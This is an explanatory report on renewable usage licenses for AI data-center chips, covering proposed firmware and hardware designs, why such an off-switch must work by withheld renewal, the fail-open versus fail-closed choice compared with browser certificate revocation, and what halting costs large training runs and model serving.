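# What an AI chip should do when its usage license runs out or cannot be renewed

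## How a usage license on an AI chip works

A usage license for an AI chip is a digitally signed message that permits one particular chip to do a stated amount of work or run for a stated time. AI chips here are the processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) built for data centers, that companies use to train and run large AI models. Unlike an ordinary chip, which runs for anyone who has it and can power it, a licensed chip would run only while it held a valid license. Its owner would have to keep getting new licenses from an issuer, meaning the person, company, agency or group whose signature makes a license valid. The chip itself reads the usage license, which is different from an export license, a government's permission to ship chips abroad, although an issuer could link the two.

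Researchers mostly call the scheme "offline licensing" because the chip needs no live connection to the issuer. The owner can transfer the license file to the chip by any route. The scheme is a proposal, and most of what follows describes designs that have not been built.

### Why anyone would license chip use

Usage licenses are most often proposed as a way to enforce export controls. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it relies on exporters to check their buyers against a list of barred organizations. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes how one smuggler got around these checks. He set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped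 them to China, where they would work as well as anywhere else. If the chips had needed licenses, their new owner would have had to keep obtaining them under a false application for as long as the chips were in use. A thief could use stolen chips only until their current licenses ran out.

Licensing could also limit very large training runs, because an issuer that limits how much work each chip may do also limits the total computation its licensees can put into a model. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) considers this use as well as the prevention of smuggling. It suggests that if a frontier model turned out to have very dangerous capabilities, regulators could broadly withhold new licenses without first finding out who was running what on which machines.

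Governments or companies that distrust one another could also use licenses to share control over large runs. They could agree that a license is valid only if enough of them sign it (k-of-n approval). O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, argue that such enforcement would make each party more confident that the others were complying, and so give it more reason to cooperate on safety standards. Nobody has yet been able to test this prediction about how states would behave.

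Two reports introduced the idea to the policy literature in January 2024. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, published on 8 January, proposed "operating licenses" for data-center chips. A security module on the chip would let it function only with a license key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, much as some proprietary software needs a product key. RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues, on 18 January (Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* has a copy of RAND's page for it). The RAND report's immediate aim, according to its subtitle, was to develop technical solutions that would exempt certain chips from export control. The Commerce Department had asked for such proposals in October 2023, so a chipmaker that built in the right mechanism might hope to sell where it otherwise could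 not.

### One license cycle

Both reports surveyed several mechanisms and left the engineering of licenses for later. Petrie worked on that engineering, aiming for the simplest version that could be deployed on chips quickly, if possible through an update to chips already sold.

A digital signature is data computed from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message. Firmware is the low-level software, stored with the chip, that starts it up and controls its hardware. Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its own identity, firmware or use.

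In Petrie's design, a license is a small file that the regulator issues and signs. It has three fields: the number of clock cycles it allows, the identity of the chip it is for, and its own ID number. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces the chip's circuits. Petrie's example license allows 10^15 cycles. At two billion cycles a second, roughly the top speed of NVIDIA's H100, that compute budget lasts a little under six days of continuous running.

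When the chip starts up, the firmware looks in local memory for an unused license and puts what it finds through four checks:

1. The device ID in the license must match the chip's own. Otherwise an owner could buy one license and run a thousand chips on it.
2. The license ID must be higher than that of any license the chip has already used, which prevents an owner from loading the same file again.
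3. The allowance must be a reasonable number (Petrie's example of an unreasonable one is a negative number).
4. The signature must fit the message and the regulator's public key. The firmware contains that key, and the manufacturer's own signature on the firmware protects the key from alteration.

If the license passes, the chip records the license's ID as used and adds the allowance to the meter, the on-chip counter that subtracts work done from the compute budget. The chip then works normally until the meter reaches zero, when it halts and looks for another license. If it finds one, the cycle repeats. Petrie would like the chip to store several licenses at once so that an approved user isn't interrupted needlessly. If the chip finds no license, it sends an error message requesting more licenses and does no further computation until a valid one arrives.

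Issuing licenses could be routine. The owner sends the chips' device IDs to the regulator, by email in the simplest case, perhaps with information about the chips' purpose and location. The regulator confirms that this owner may use the chips and signs a batch of licenses. Petrie would let the chip manufacturer distribute the signed files from its existing servers but not decide who gets a license, since a company that fears bad publicity from turning customers down has a conflict of interest. Before signing the next batch, the regulator could demand attestation that the chips had used the last one. Otherwise, an owner could stockpile licenses and keep running the chips long after the regulator had stopped issuing new ones.

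Petrie suggests recording used licenses in eFuses, microscopic fuses that the chip can blow once and never restore, so that the owner cannot overwrite the record. He guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them to spare. If it has a hundred and each license uses one, licenses of 10^15 cycles would cover about 580 days of continuous running, after which the chip could accept no more. Restarts would shorten this, because in Petrie's design a chip that loses power also loses its unused cycles. If it kept the count in ordinary memory, the owner could copy the memory while the count was full, use up the cycles, and write the copy back. Every restart therefore requires a new license and, on the same assumption, another fuse, so a chip that restarted daily would run out of fuses in about 100 days. Putting more cycles in each license, as Petrie proposes, would make the fuses last longer,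 but it would also let a chip run longer after the regulator has decided to stop it. For a chip with no suitable memory, he suggests generating a new request at each start-up, containing random data so that an old reply cannot be reused.

This is an early design, which Petrie calls a "somewhat opinionated best guess". It assumes that the chip rejects both altered firmware and older versions that lack the license check. Petrie infers from a product brief that the H100 has these protections, but he could not tell from the brief how much free secure memory it has. He says that someone with physical access and good equipment might defeat the mechanism, but hopes it would be hard to do this reliably to thousands of chips. The firmware version was meant as a stopgap for two to four years, until manufacturers could build a sturdier check into the hardware.

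Later proposals build on it. O'Gara and colleagues adopt Petrie's example license and his defenses against forgery and reuse, and present them alongside RAND's more general scheme, in which any licensing system consists of licenses, meters and "throttling actions". *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) moves toward a more flexible mechanism meant for international governance. In the version described in the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), a processor on the device enforces whatever rules the decision-makers have adopted, such as compliance with a licensing scheme or a cap on the size of computations.

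### Licenses measured in work and licenses measured in time

The periodically renewed key in the first CNAS report amounts to a license for a set period of time, while Petrie's license covers a set amount of work. The two behave much alike when a chip is busy around the clock, but when it is idle, only the time-based license continues to run down.

A time-based license burdens an owner more than a cycle-based one when the owner's machines stand idle between projects or wait for repair, because it runs down even while the chip is unused. If two identical chips spend a month in a warehouse, one with an unused license for 10^15 cycles and the other with a seven-day license, the first can start work as soon as it is installed. The second chip's license will have expired three weeks earlier, and the chip can do nothing until the issuer renews the license.

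The issuer, by contrast, is better off with a time-based license, because it knows in advance when the license will end. A work budget has no fixed end date, since the owner chooses how fast to spend it. If a chip ran only a tenth of the time and its meter stopped in between, the six-day budget would last about two months. An owner who expected the issuer to refuse renewal could also save the budget for the most important work. However, a time-based license requires the chip to have a clock that the owner cannot set back and that keeps time with the power off.

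Clock cycles measure work only roughly. A chip's clock can keep ticking while its arithmetic circuits wait for data, so a chip that is switched on but idle may still use up its budget unless it slows or stops the clock. Petrie accepts this imprecision. He wanted only to switch chips on or off, and he chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track usage time, which he thinks is simple to regulate. RAND lists other possible measures, including energy, arithmetic operations, and the volume of data moving to memory or between chips.

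The choice of measure matters most for training runs. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, one of Petrie's example licenses covers 2 × 10^20 operations. A run of 10^26 operations, the size above which a 2023 US executive order required developers to file a report, would use about half a million of these licenses. An issuer can count the licenses, but cannot tell from a count of cycles whether they were used for one enormous model or thousands of small jobs. A meter on the traffic between chips would better distinguish the two, since training across many chips depends on that traffic and a chip working alone produces hardly any.

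### Whether any AI chip has such a license today

As of early December 2026, no chipmaker appears to sell an AI chip that needs a renewable license to compute. Petrie thought a firmware version could be in use within a year, and that year is long past. CNAS wrote in its December 2024 paper that no widely deployed technology could stop an unauthorized user from running an exported AI chip. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues still called the research nascent. Their commercial precedent is Intel On Demand, which sells licenses to unlock certain functions of a chip, so it gives no evidence about how a data center would fare if whole chips depended on renewal.

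Location checking has reached AI chips in the field. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialize in renting out GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that customers use to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. It covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*, using the tool had mostly been optional until then. NVIDIA presents it as a means of verification, and nothing in the announcement makes a chip's operation depend on a license.

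Pending US legislation is also mainly about location. The Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to secure advanced chips against diversion, was still being considered for the annual defense bill in mid-November, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Supporters and critics disagree about how close the act comes to remote disabling. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* says the act forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes provides only that the act may not be read as requiring them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* notes that the Commerce Department would also have to assess further mechanisms, including ones that degrade a chip's performance or shut it off. Rehman (2026), in *Basic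 Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reads the March 2026 committee text as allowing about four years between enactment and any requirement to add such mechanisms.

### What can happen when the license runs out

A lapse is the moment when a chip has no valid license left, whatever the cause: the owner may have spent the last one, the issuer may have refused another, or a renewal may simply have failed to arrive. Petrie's chip halts at that point. CNAS, in its later paper, has the chip either throttle or turn off, and O'Gara and colleagues add that a designer could limit one capability and leave the others intact. A designer could also let the chip carry on and keep a record. That makes four possible responses:

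- Halting: the chip does no computation until a new license arrives.
- Throttling: the chip keeps working, at reduced speed.
- Restricted mode: the chip runs only certain workloads, or only in clusters up to a certain size.
- Logging only: the chip works at full function and records the unlicensed use for later inspection.

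## Establishing why a renewal has not arrived

Which of these responses makes sense depends largely on why the license lapsed. An issuer that has refused a renewal wants the chip to stop, or at least do less, but if the issuer's server has crashed, both the issuer and the owner want the chip to keep working. The chip generally cannot tell these cases apart because of how any remote off-switch has to work.

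### What the chip can detect

A lapse can have at least seven causes:

| Cause of the lapse | What the chip can detect | Who could know the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The owner spent the budget and did not ask for more | No valid license | The owner |
| The issuer's service is offline | No valid license | The issuer and its other customers |
| A network or delivery failure cut the owner off | No valid license | The owner and the carrier |
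| The issuer refused the renewal | No valid license | The issuer, and the owner if the issuer says so |
| The issuer lost its signing key | No valid license | The issuer |
| The owner is withholding messages from the chip | No valid license | The owner |
| The chip's clock or meter is faulty | Readings that disagree, or a budget that vanishes early | Possibly nobody, without an inspection |

A chip that sends a request can determine little more about why a renewal has not arrived. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes moving the license check from firmware into thousands of small circuits across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential logic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such mechanisms, calls it the most detailed design for a hardware kill switch. Each circuit generates a random number, the owner passes the number to the issuer,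 and only a license made for that number will work. If no license comes back, the circuit cannot determine whether the issuer refused the request or never received it.

Only a fault leaves a trace inside the chip, and even that trace is ambiguous. To catch tampering, Petrie's earlier firmware design could compare several readings of the chip's use and discard the remaining budget if they disagreed. But a worn-out component could produce the same disagreement as an attacker with a probe, and the honest owner would then lose the budget too. Both this design and the 2025 one lose their allowance at every restart, so an ordinary power cut is enough to cause a lapse.

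### Why an off-switch has to work by silence

The obvious alternative is to let chips run by default and send a "stop" message to the ones that should not. The argument against this is short:

1. Every message to the chip passes through equipment that the owner controls.
2. The owner can discard any message, but cannot forge one that needs the issuer's signature.
3. An owner who wants to keep computing will discard a message that would stop the chip.
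4. So a switch that depends on a stop message fails against exactly the owners it is for.
5. The same owner will gladly deliver a message that lets the chip continue. If the chip regularly needs one, the issuer can stop the chip by no longer sending it.
6. But permission also fails to arrive when the issuer is offline or the network is down. The chip therefore receives the same thing, namely nothing, in a refusal and in an outage.

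*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) puts the first five steps into a footnote. It calls a license that the issuer can decline to renew "the only reliable way" to build a remote off-switch, because the owner "ultimately controls what information reaches" the device. Petrie makes the same point with chips that may be in unknown places, shielded and disconnected from the internet. Giving the chip its own radio receiver would not solve the problem, since a metal enclosure would block the signal. He calls the renewable license a dead man's switch, after the control on a train that applies the brakes when the driver lets go.

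The sixth step follows from the other five. Petrie considers a severed connection as one of several threats to the system, and proposes licenses that last for days and backup ways of delivering them. These remedies make an outage less likely to cause a lapse, but they do not help the chip recognize that an outage has occurred.

The third step is the most open to challenge because it is false of most owners. A cloud company would probably obey a lawful order to stop, so a telephone call would be enough. But the argument requires only that some owners would block the message, such as smugglers, thieves or a government that has broken an agreement. The chip cannot tell these owners from cooperative ones either, so a switch that works on uncooperative owners also exposes cooperative owners to the risk of outages.

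One way to get a message past an owner who would rather block it is to attach it to something the owner wants. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes this for rule changes, since an owner could otherwise never install an update that tightened the rules. Each license would specify a minimum version of the rules, and the chip would not run on an older one, so the owner would have to accept the new rules to get more running time. This method cannot deliver a refusal to renew, because a refusal grants no running time and the owner therefore has no reason to let it through.

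### What might separate a refusal from an outage

An issuer could sign its refusals so that a chip can verify them, but the owner would carry these messages to the chip too. If the chip stopped on a refusal but kept running through an outage, a refused owner would delete the refusal, and the chip would respond as if there were an outage. The owner would deliver a refusal only if doing so was to their advantage, for example if the chip stopped immediately when it received no reply but allowed a day for saving work when it received a signed refusal. An issuer that would rather not defend a refusal in public could also leave the request unanswered and blame a technical problem.

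An owner would want the chip to receive a signed notice of outage, but it is hard to find someone to sign one. The issuer cannot sign if its signing system is down, and will not if it is quietly refusing to renew the license. Notices signed in advance would let owners declare an outage whenever they liked. An independent monitor could test whether the issuer's service was responding and sign a notice if it was not. But if that notice let the chip run longer, it would in effect be a license, and the monitor would be a second issuer. The monitor also could not vouch for a failure at the owner's end, because it could not tell remotely whether a data center's cable had been cut by accident or unplugged by the owner.

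Additional delivery routes are easier to arrange. Petrie suggests satellite links and physically transporting storage devices. Petrie and Aarne mention data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction, so an isolated data center could receive licenses without any risk of leaking its own data. (A diode alone would not be enough for Petrie's hardware design, in which the chip must first send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers.) If three routes each failed independently on one day in a hundred, all three would fail together on about one day in a million, so a failure to receive anything by any route would be hard to attribute to chance network problems. However, either the issuer or the owner can block all the routes at once, because every route starts with the issuer and ends with the owner.

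People outside the chip are better placed than the chip itself to find out why a renewal has not arrived. If an issuer stops renewing for everybody, its customers will find out by talking to one another. An issuer could also publish each license as it signed it, since a license for one chip doesn't work on any other. An owner who complained that a renewal had never arrived would then have to explain why they hadn't downloaded it. Publishing licenses would reveal something about how many chips an owner runs, which some owners would resent.

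Proving that an issuer did not sign something is much harder than proving that it did. Petrie and colleagues observe that a license is itself proof that someone issued it, but no comparable proof exists when nobody has issued one. Petrie and Aarne, discussing the similar case of rule updates, think the proof would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the signing key. Outsiders' findings can inform a court or a regulator, but to change what the chip does, somebody must turn them into a signed message, and the owner again decides whether to deliver it.

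An issuer could withhold renewals from one chip while still answering others, as a related proposal illustrates. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that enter a restricted mode unless they can confirm their location by exchanging timed signals with a trusted machine, called a landmark. The landmark's operator could disable a particular chip by ignoring its signals. Anonymous signals would make it harder to single out a chip, but the operator might then refuse to answer anonymous signals at all. Usage licenses of the kind Petrie describes lack even this partial defense, because each license names its chip.

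### Failing open and failing closed

Because the chip cannot tell why a renewal has not arrived, its designer must decide beforehand what it will do without one. A system fails open if it treats a missing answer as permission, and fails closed if it treats it as a refusal. Builders choose between the two by judging which mistake would be worse, so an electric lock on a fire exit releases when the power goes out, while a bank vault stays locked.

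When a license lapses, a chip that halts fails closed, and one that only logs the lapse fails open. Throttling and restricted mode fall between the two. If the chip fails open, an owner who was refused renewal can keep using it for as long as they can block messages to it, which may be for the life of the chip. Failing closed stops every honest owner whose outage outlasts the licenses they already hold.

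### How web browsers dealt with an unreachable server

Browsers have long faced a similar choice. This is only an analogy, but their history shows what people did when both options turned out badly.

A website proves its identity with a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular domain name. The organization that signs it is called a certificate authority. If someone steals the site's secret key, the authority can revoke the certificate before it expires. For years, browsers checked for revocations mainly by querying the authority's server, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). Browsers therefore needed a rule for what to do if the server did not respond.

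Nearly all browsers failed open, meaning that they loaded a site even when they could not check whether its certificate had been revoked. *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), a post on the browser-security blog ImperialViolet, describes a test in which the blogger sent browser traffic through a proxy that answered every revocation check with an error. Internet Explorer 8 and Safari loaded the site with no sign of trouble. Firefox removed a badge that marks extra identity checks, and Chrome on Windows displayed a small warning that the blogger expected most people to ignore. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, later documented in *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* that the browser by default ignored the check for ordinary certificates if no valid answer came within two seconds.

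Browsers had good reasons to fail open. A hotel's Wi-Fi login page may need a secure connection while the hotel blocks everything else, including the authority's server. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) adds that if every browser failed closed, an attacker could take down many websites by flooding one authority's server with traffic. But ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compares a check that fails open to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because someone able to impersonate a website, such as the operator of a fake hotspot, can usually block the revocation check too.

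Website owners could choose to fail closed by using a certificate with a marker called Must-Staple, which instructed browsers to reject the site unless it presented a recent signed statement from the authority that the certificate was still good. This is close to a usage license, because the party that needs the permission has to fetch and show it. Must-Staple was not widely adopted. Helme, in *Let's Encrypt to End OCSP Support in 2025*, attributes this to site owners' reluctance to make their sites' availability depend on a server they did not control.

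The web has since moved away from live checks in two ways. The first is to send browsers a list of revocations in advance. According to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025), Firefox now stores a compressed list of all revocations and updates it every 12 hours, whereas Chrome's equivalent covers about 1% of them. To hide a revocation, an attacker has to keep blocking the updates. This is difficult for someone running a fake hotspot that a laptop joins for an hour, but it would be easy for a chip's owner, so this half of the web's solution does not work for chips.

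The other direction, making certificates expire sooner, does carry over. ImperialViolet proposed in 2011 that certificates last only a few days and renew automatically, so that an authority could revoke one by not renewing it. Nobody would then notice a six-hour outage at an authority, and only an outage of days would matter. In April 2025 the certificate authorities and browser makers voted 29 to 0, with five abstentions, to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47 by March 2029 (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC081v3*, 2025). One of the ballot's several reasons is that status servers are unreliable while expiry dates are "incredibly reliable". Let's Encrypt, the largest authority, turned off its OCSP service that August. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, since live checks told the authority who was visiting which site, so the closure was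 not simply a judgment on failing open.

In January 2026 Let's Encrypt made 160-hour certificates available to everyone. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, justifies them on the grounds that revocation is unreliable, but says there is no plan to make them the default because not every site has automated its renewals. In July 2026 the vast majority of the certificates Let's Encrypt issued still lasted 90 days, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. So the web's engineers have largely accepted the principle behind usage licenses, that permission should expire unless somebody renews it, but have been slower to accept short intervals. For a chip, the interval governs both the shortest interruption that could stop it (its outage tolerance) and how long it could keep running after a refusal (its stopping delay).

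Two differences limit the comparison. First, on the web an intruder blocks the check, while the site and its visitor both want it to succeed. With a licensed chip, the owner may block the check, with plenty of time and full control of the building, so failing open is a weaker defense for chips than it was for browsers. Second, a site can renew its certificate more or less automatically by showing that it controls its domain name, and if one authority refuses, the site can apply to another. A chip's issuer may have wide discretion to refuse, and the chip accepts only the signatures its maker built it to accept.

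## Deciding whether the chip should halt

Both of Petrie's designs halt the chip when a license lapses. The firmware design relies on a single check, whereas the 2025 design requires a separate license for each of thousands of circuits, and the chip cannot compute correctly if any circuit lacks one.

### Thousands of switches on one chip

Petrie calls these circuits security blocks. Each controls a simple function that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or routing data. A block might, for example, be the switch that sends a packet of data left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. A block works like this:

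1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and its function is off.
2. The block generates a fresh 128-bit random number. A controller on the chip can collect these numbers from all the blocks, and the owner sends them to the issuer.
3. If the issuer approves, it signs a license for each number, and the owner returns the licenses to the chip.
4. The block checks its license against the issuer's public key, which is part of the circuit's wiring. If the signature is valid, the allowance goes up by a set amount.
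5. Every operation the block performs takes one off the allowance. At zero, the function switches off until another license arrives.

A usage license in this design covers a single block rather than a whole chip. The block holds only a public key, so it contains no secret to extract.

The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of a block and takes about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors a gate, Petrie puts the block at under 40,000 transistors. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of the chip. He wants so many because anyone trying to run the chip without a license would have to defeat each one without damaging the logic beside it.

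The same redundancy gives the chip more ways to stop by mistake. Petrie acknowledges that a flawed block could prevent legitimate use, and expects the methods chipmakers already use on other circuit components to limit this risk. Those methods would have to work very well, because even if each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing permanently, about one in a hundred chips with 10,000 blocks would contain a failed one.

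Licensing every block separately also requires the issuer to sign far more licenses. In a footnote, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licenses a day for every block, which comes to two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second. His firmware design, with one six-day license per chip, would need about 170,000 a day for the same million chips. Computers can sign two billion licenses a day, and the random numbers total only about 32 gigabytes a day. But no official could review individual requests, so in practice the issuer would approve owners or batches of chips and leave the rest to software. If that software failed for longer than the licenses lasted, every licensed chip would halt.

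### What a halt does to work in progress

In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one model and exchange results after every step. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes such runs at Meta, where a step takes about 20 seconds. In the usual synchronous method, every chip must finish a step before any can start the next, so one halted chip stops the rest. The whole run then restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and everything else needed to resume training. With 100,000 GPUs, ordinary faults interrupt the run about every 18 minutes and a restart takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves only 44% of the time for training. Reconnecting the chips alone takes about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs.

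To limit such stalls, Meta divides the chips into 10 to 20 groups, each with a full copy of the model. If a chip fails, its group drops out and catches up later while the others keep training. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall to three minutes and raised effective training time to 80%. Such a system would also limit the disruption if licenses lapsed on only a few chips. It would not help if the issuer refused to renew any of an owner's licenses, because licenses would run out in every group and on the spare chips that operators keep to replace failed ones.

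With synchronous training, an owner would want all the licenses to expire together, since ten separate lapses would stop the run ten times. If the chips train in independent groups, the owner would do better to stagger the expiry dates across groups, so that a short outage stops only one of them.

How the chip stops also matters. In Petrie's design each block counts its own operations, so a block on a busy path could reach zero well before one on a quiet path. Unless the designer makes the whole chip stop when the first block reaches zero, it may keep producing wrong results, which are hard to trace. During Meta's training on about 32,000 GPUs, numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven machines in investigations lasting from several hours to several days. A chip that stops without a message also causes delays. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*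 (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a hung job produces no log entries until a timeout 30 or 60 minutes later. A chip should therefore halt completely and send an error message with the reason, as in Petrie's firmware design.

A service that answers users' requests can usually shift work from failed chips to others. But one copy of a large model may run on dozens or hundreds of GPUs, and *GhostServe* (2026) notes that a single failed device can bring down the entire serving process. Requests in progress lose their working memory, which took more than 20 seconds to recompute in experiments reported in *FailSafe* (2025). The greater loss is capacity, because a failed machine contributes nothing until it has reloaded the model, as *LUMEN* (2026) explains. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) puts a restart at several minutes and says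 that operators routinely keep spare GPUs to cover for machines that are restarting. Users might never notice a license lapse on one machine, but a lapse across the whole fleet would stop the spares too, and the service would be down until new licenses arrived and the model had reloaded.

A scientific simulation behaves much like a training run. A weather model, for instance, computes each moment from the one before and usually splits neighboring regions across different chips, so one halted chip holds up the others. Most simulations can finish late without much harm, but a storm forecast has to finish before the storm arrives.

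### Abrupt stops and warned stops

If the chips stop without warning, the owner loses all work since the last checkpoint. The size of the loss depends on how often the operator saves. Meta's system saves to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. Wan and colleagues describe similar intervals as common, but their own system at ByteDance can save after every step while slowing training by less than 0.9%. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) analyzes a 504-GPU cluster that saved much less often, every 1.4 to 3.3 hours depending on the stage of training. Across 23 abnormal stops, the cluster lost an average of 0.98 hours of work per stop. Loading the checkpoint and data at the start of a session took another 33 minutes on average.

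On a bigger cluster, the same delay wastes far more computing. *Checkmate* (2025) calculates that with 16,000 GPUs and a checkpoint every 30 minutes, each failure means repeating 4,096 GPU-hours of work on average. Meta reported 419 failures while training its Llama 3 405B model, so the repeated work could have cost $15 million, or about $36,000 per failure.

Operators choose the interval between saves by weighing the time spent saving against the work they expect to lose. If a save takes time δ and failures come M apart on average, the best interval under the standard Young/Daly formula is √(2δM). The formula applies to any long computation with random failures, including a simulation. On the cluster that Lablup studied, a save took about 18 seconds in the main stage of training and failures came about 56 hours apart. The best interval was about 45 minutes, a third of the interval the cluster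 used.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of the running time that halts would take. Suppose lapsed licenses caused one brief stop a week, without warning, on top of that cluster's existing failures. M would fall to about 42 hours and the best interval to 39 minutes. Saving and repeating work would then take 1.5% of running time instead of 1.3%, and reloading after the extra stop would take another 0.3%. An operator who saved at the best interval would therefore lose about half a percent of the run to these halts, plus however long the chips waited for their licenses.

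A warning before the chip halts would avoid most of the repeated work. In Lablup's records, some deliberate stops shortly after a checkpoint lost only three to six minutes of work, while some unexpected failures lost two to three hours.

The meter shows in advance when the license will run out, so the issuer would not have to grant extra running time for saving a checkpoint. The owner's software could save one when, say, five minutes of allowance remained, which is ample if a step takes 20 seconds and a save about half a minute. The chip would still stop when the allowance reached zero, and the owner would have done no more work than the license allowed. In Petrie's 2025 design, the software would have to watch for the lowest allowance on any block of any chip in the run. It could save near the end of every license, whether or not the owner expected a renewal. With two licenses a day, these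 saves would take less than 0.1% of the time.

If the owner misses this chance, the state of the run may be stuck inside the chip. To save a checkpoint, the chip has to copy data from its memory to the host computer, and Petrie wants auditors to confirm that security blocks control every path for routing data or computing. A halted chip that still had power might keep its memory intact and resume when a license came. By then the software on the other machines would probably have stopped waiting for it, since Meta's system treats a GPU as failed after 60 seconds. A designer could leave one path open for copying data out after the arithmetic stopped. This would give the owner no further computation, but it would be an exception to Petrie's rule, and the designer would have to make sure that nobody could use the path for anything else.

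A warning does not help when a power cut ends the work and wipes out the allowance at the same moment, or when a chip discards its budget because its meters disagree. It also does not shorten the reload or the wait for a license. It saves little for a live service, because the model is already in storage and the operator's loss is capacity. The operator could still use the warning to finish the requests in progress and send new ones to another provider, if one had licensed chips to spare.

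### Why some people want a complete stop

Halting limits how much computation an owner can do after being refused a renewal. Suppose the smuggler's 2,400 chips each held one of Petrie's example licenses, worth about 2 × 10^20 operations. Together they could perform about 4.8 × 10^23 more operations before halting, less than half a percent of a 10^26-operation training run. If the chips could keep working at any speed, however slow, the total would keep growing for as long as they lasted.

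The chip does not need to identify what it is running. Petrie thinks his firmware design would probably be simpler to build than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA introduced in 2021, because those had to tell one kind of workload from another. This also gives owners some privacy, since a chip that only counts cycles does not need to examine their work. An inspector can easily test the rule by leaving a chip without a license and checking that it computes nothing.

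*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes an international "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would prevent anyone from training a model above an agreed amount of computation. These include usage licenses, caps on cluster size, export controls and limits on chip production. Under the licenses, a national regulator or treaty body would set each chip's compute budget, and a chip that had used it up would shut down or slow severely. Renewals could be automatic in normal times. But the authority could refuse to renew the license of a chip already sold and installed if the chip had moved to a prohibited country, if its owner had links to a barred organization, or if the risks from AI had grown too high.

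Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that voluntary measures will not be enough, because developers have strong economic and political incentives to break nonbinding agreements. They concede that the firmware version of licensing is weak against tampering, and they warn that a developer could get around a cap on each chip's computation by splitting a large run into smaller ones. The threshold would also need regular revision, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation a capable model requires.

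The proposal makes a good case for having some way to stop chips in an emergency, but a weaker one for using licenses to pause training in particular. If the issuer refuses to renew a license, the chip stops all its work, including answering customers' queries and running simulations as well as training models. To pause only the large training runs, the authority would have to know which chips were working on them, and it can't learn that from a count of operations. The pause would also not begin until the existing licenses ran out.

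### What a mistaken halt would cost

The harm from a mistaken halt depends mainly on how long it lasts and how many chips it affects. The Llama 3 training run had an unexpected interruption about every three hours over 54 days and still finished, so one more brief stop would hardly have mattered. But if an error at the issuer had left all 16,384 of its GPUs without licenses for six hours, they would have sat idle for about 98,000 GPU-hours and spent about 4,096 more repeating lost work. A perfectly timed checkpoint would have avoided only the repeated work, about 4% of the total. Operators keep spare machines for ordinary failures, which usually affect one machine at a time, but an issuer's error can stop the spares too.

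If the issuer lost its signing keys, the halt could be permanent. Petrie lists the destruction of every copy of the keys as a threat to his design and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. If the chips throttled or only logged the lapse instead of halting, their owners would still have working hardware after such a loss.

NVIDIA opposes any such control. It argues in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) that a kill switch creates a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. It compares this to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake, and points out that its GPUs are in CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in selling chips without restrictions, and parts of its argument do not fit usage licenses. It objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge,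 but an owner who has to fetch licenses knows the control exists. The licensing proposals also concern data-center chips, so a scanner with its own processor could stay outside the scheme. But a hospital that sends its scans to a model in a licensed data center would still be exposed to a shutdown, and the warning about a single point of failure applies directly to an issuer whose signature every chip needs.

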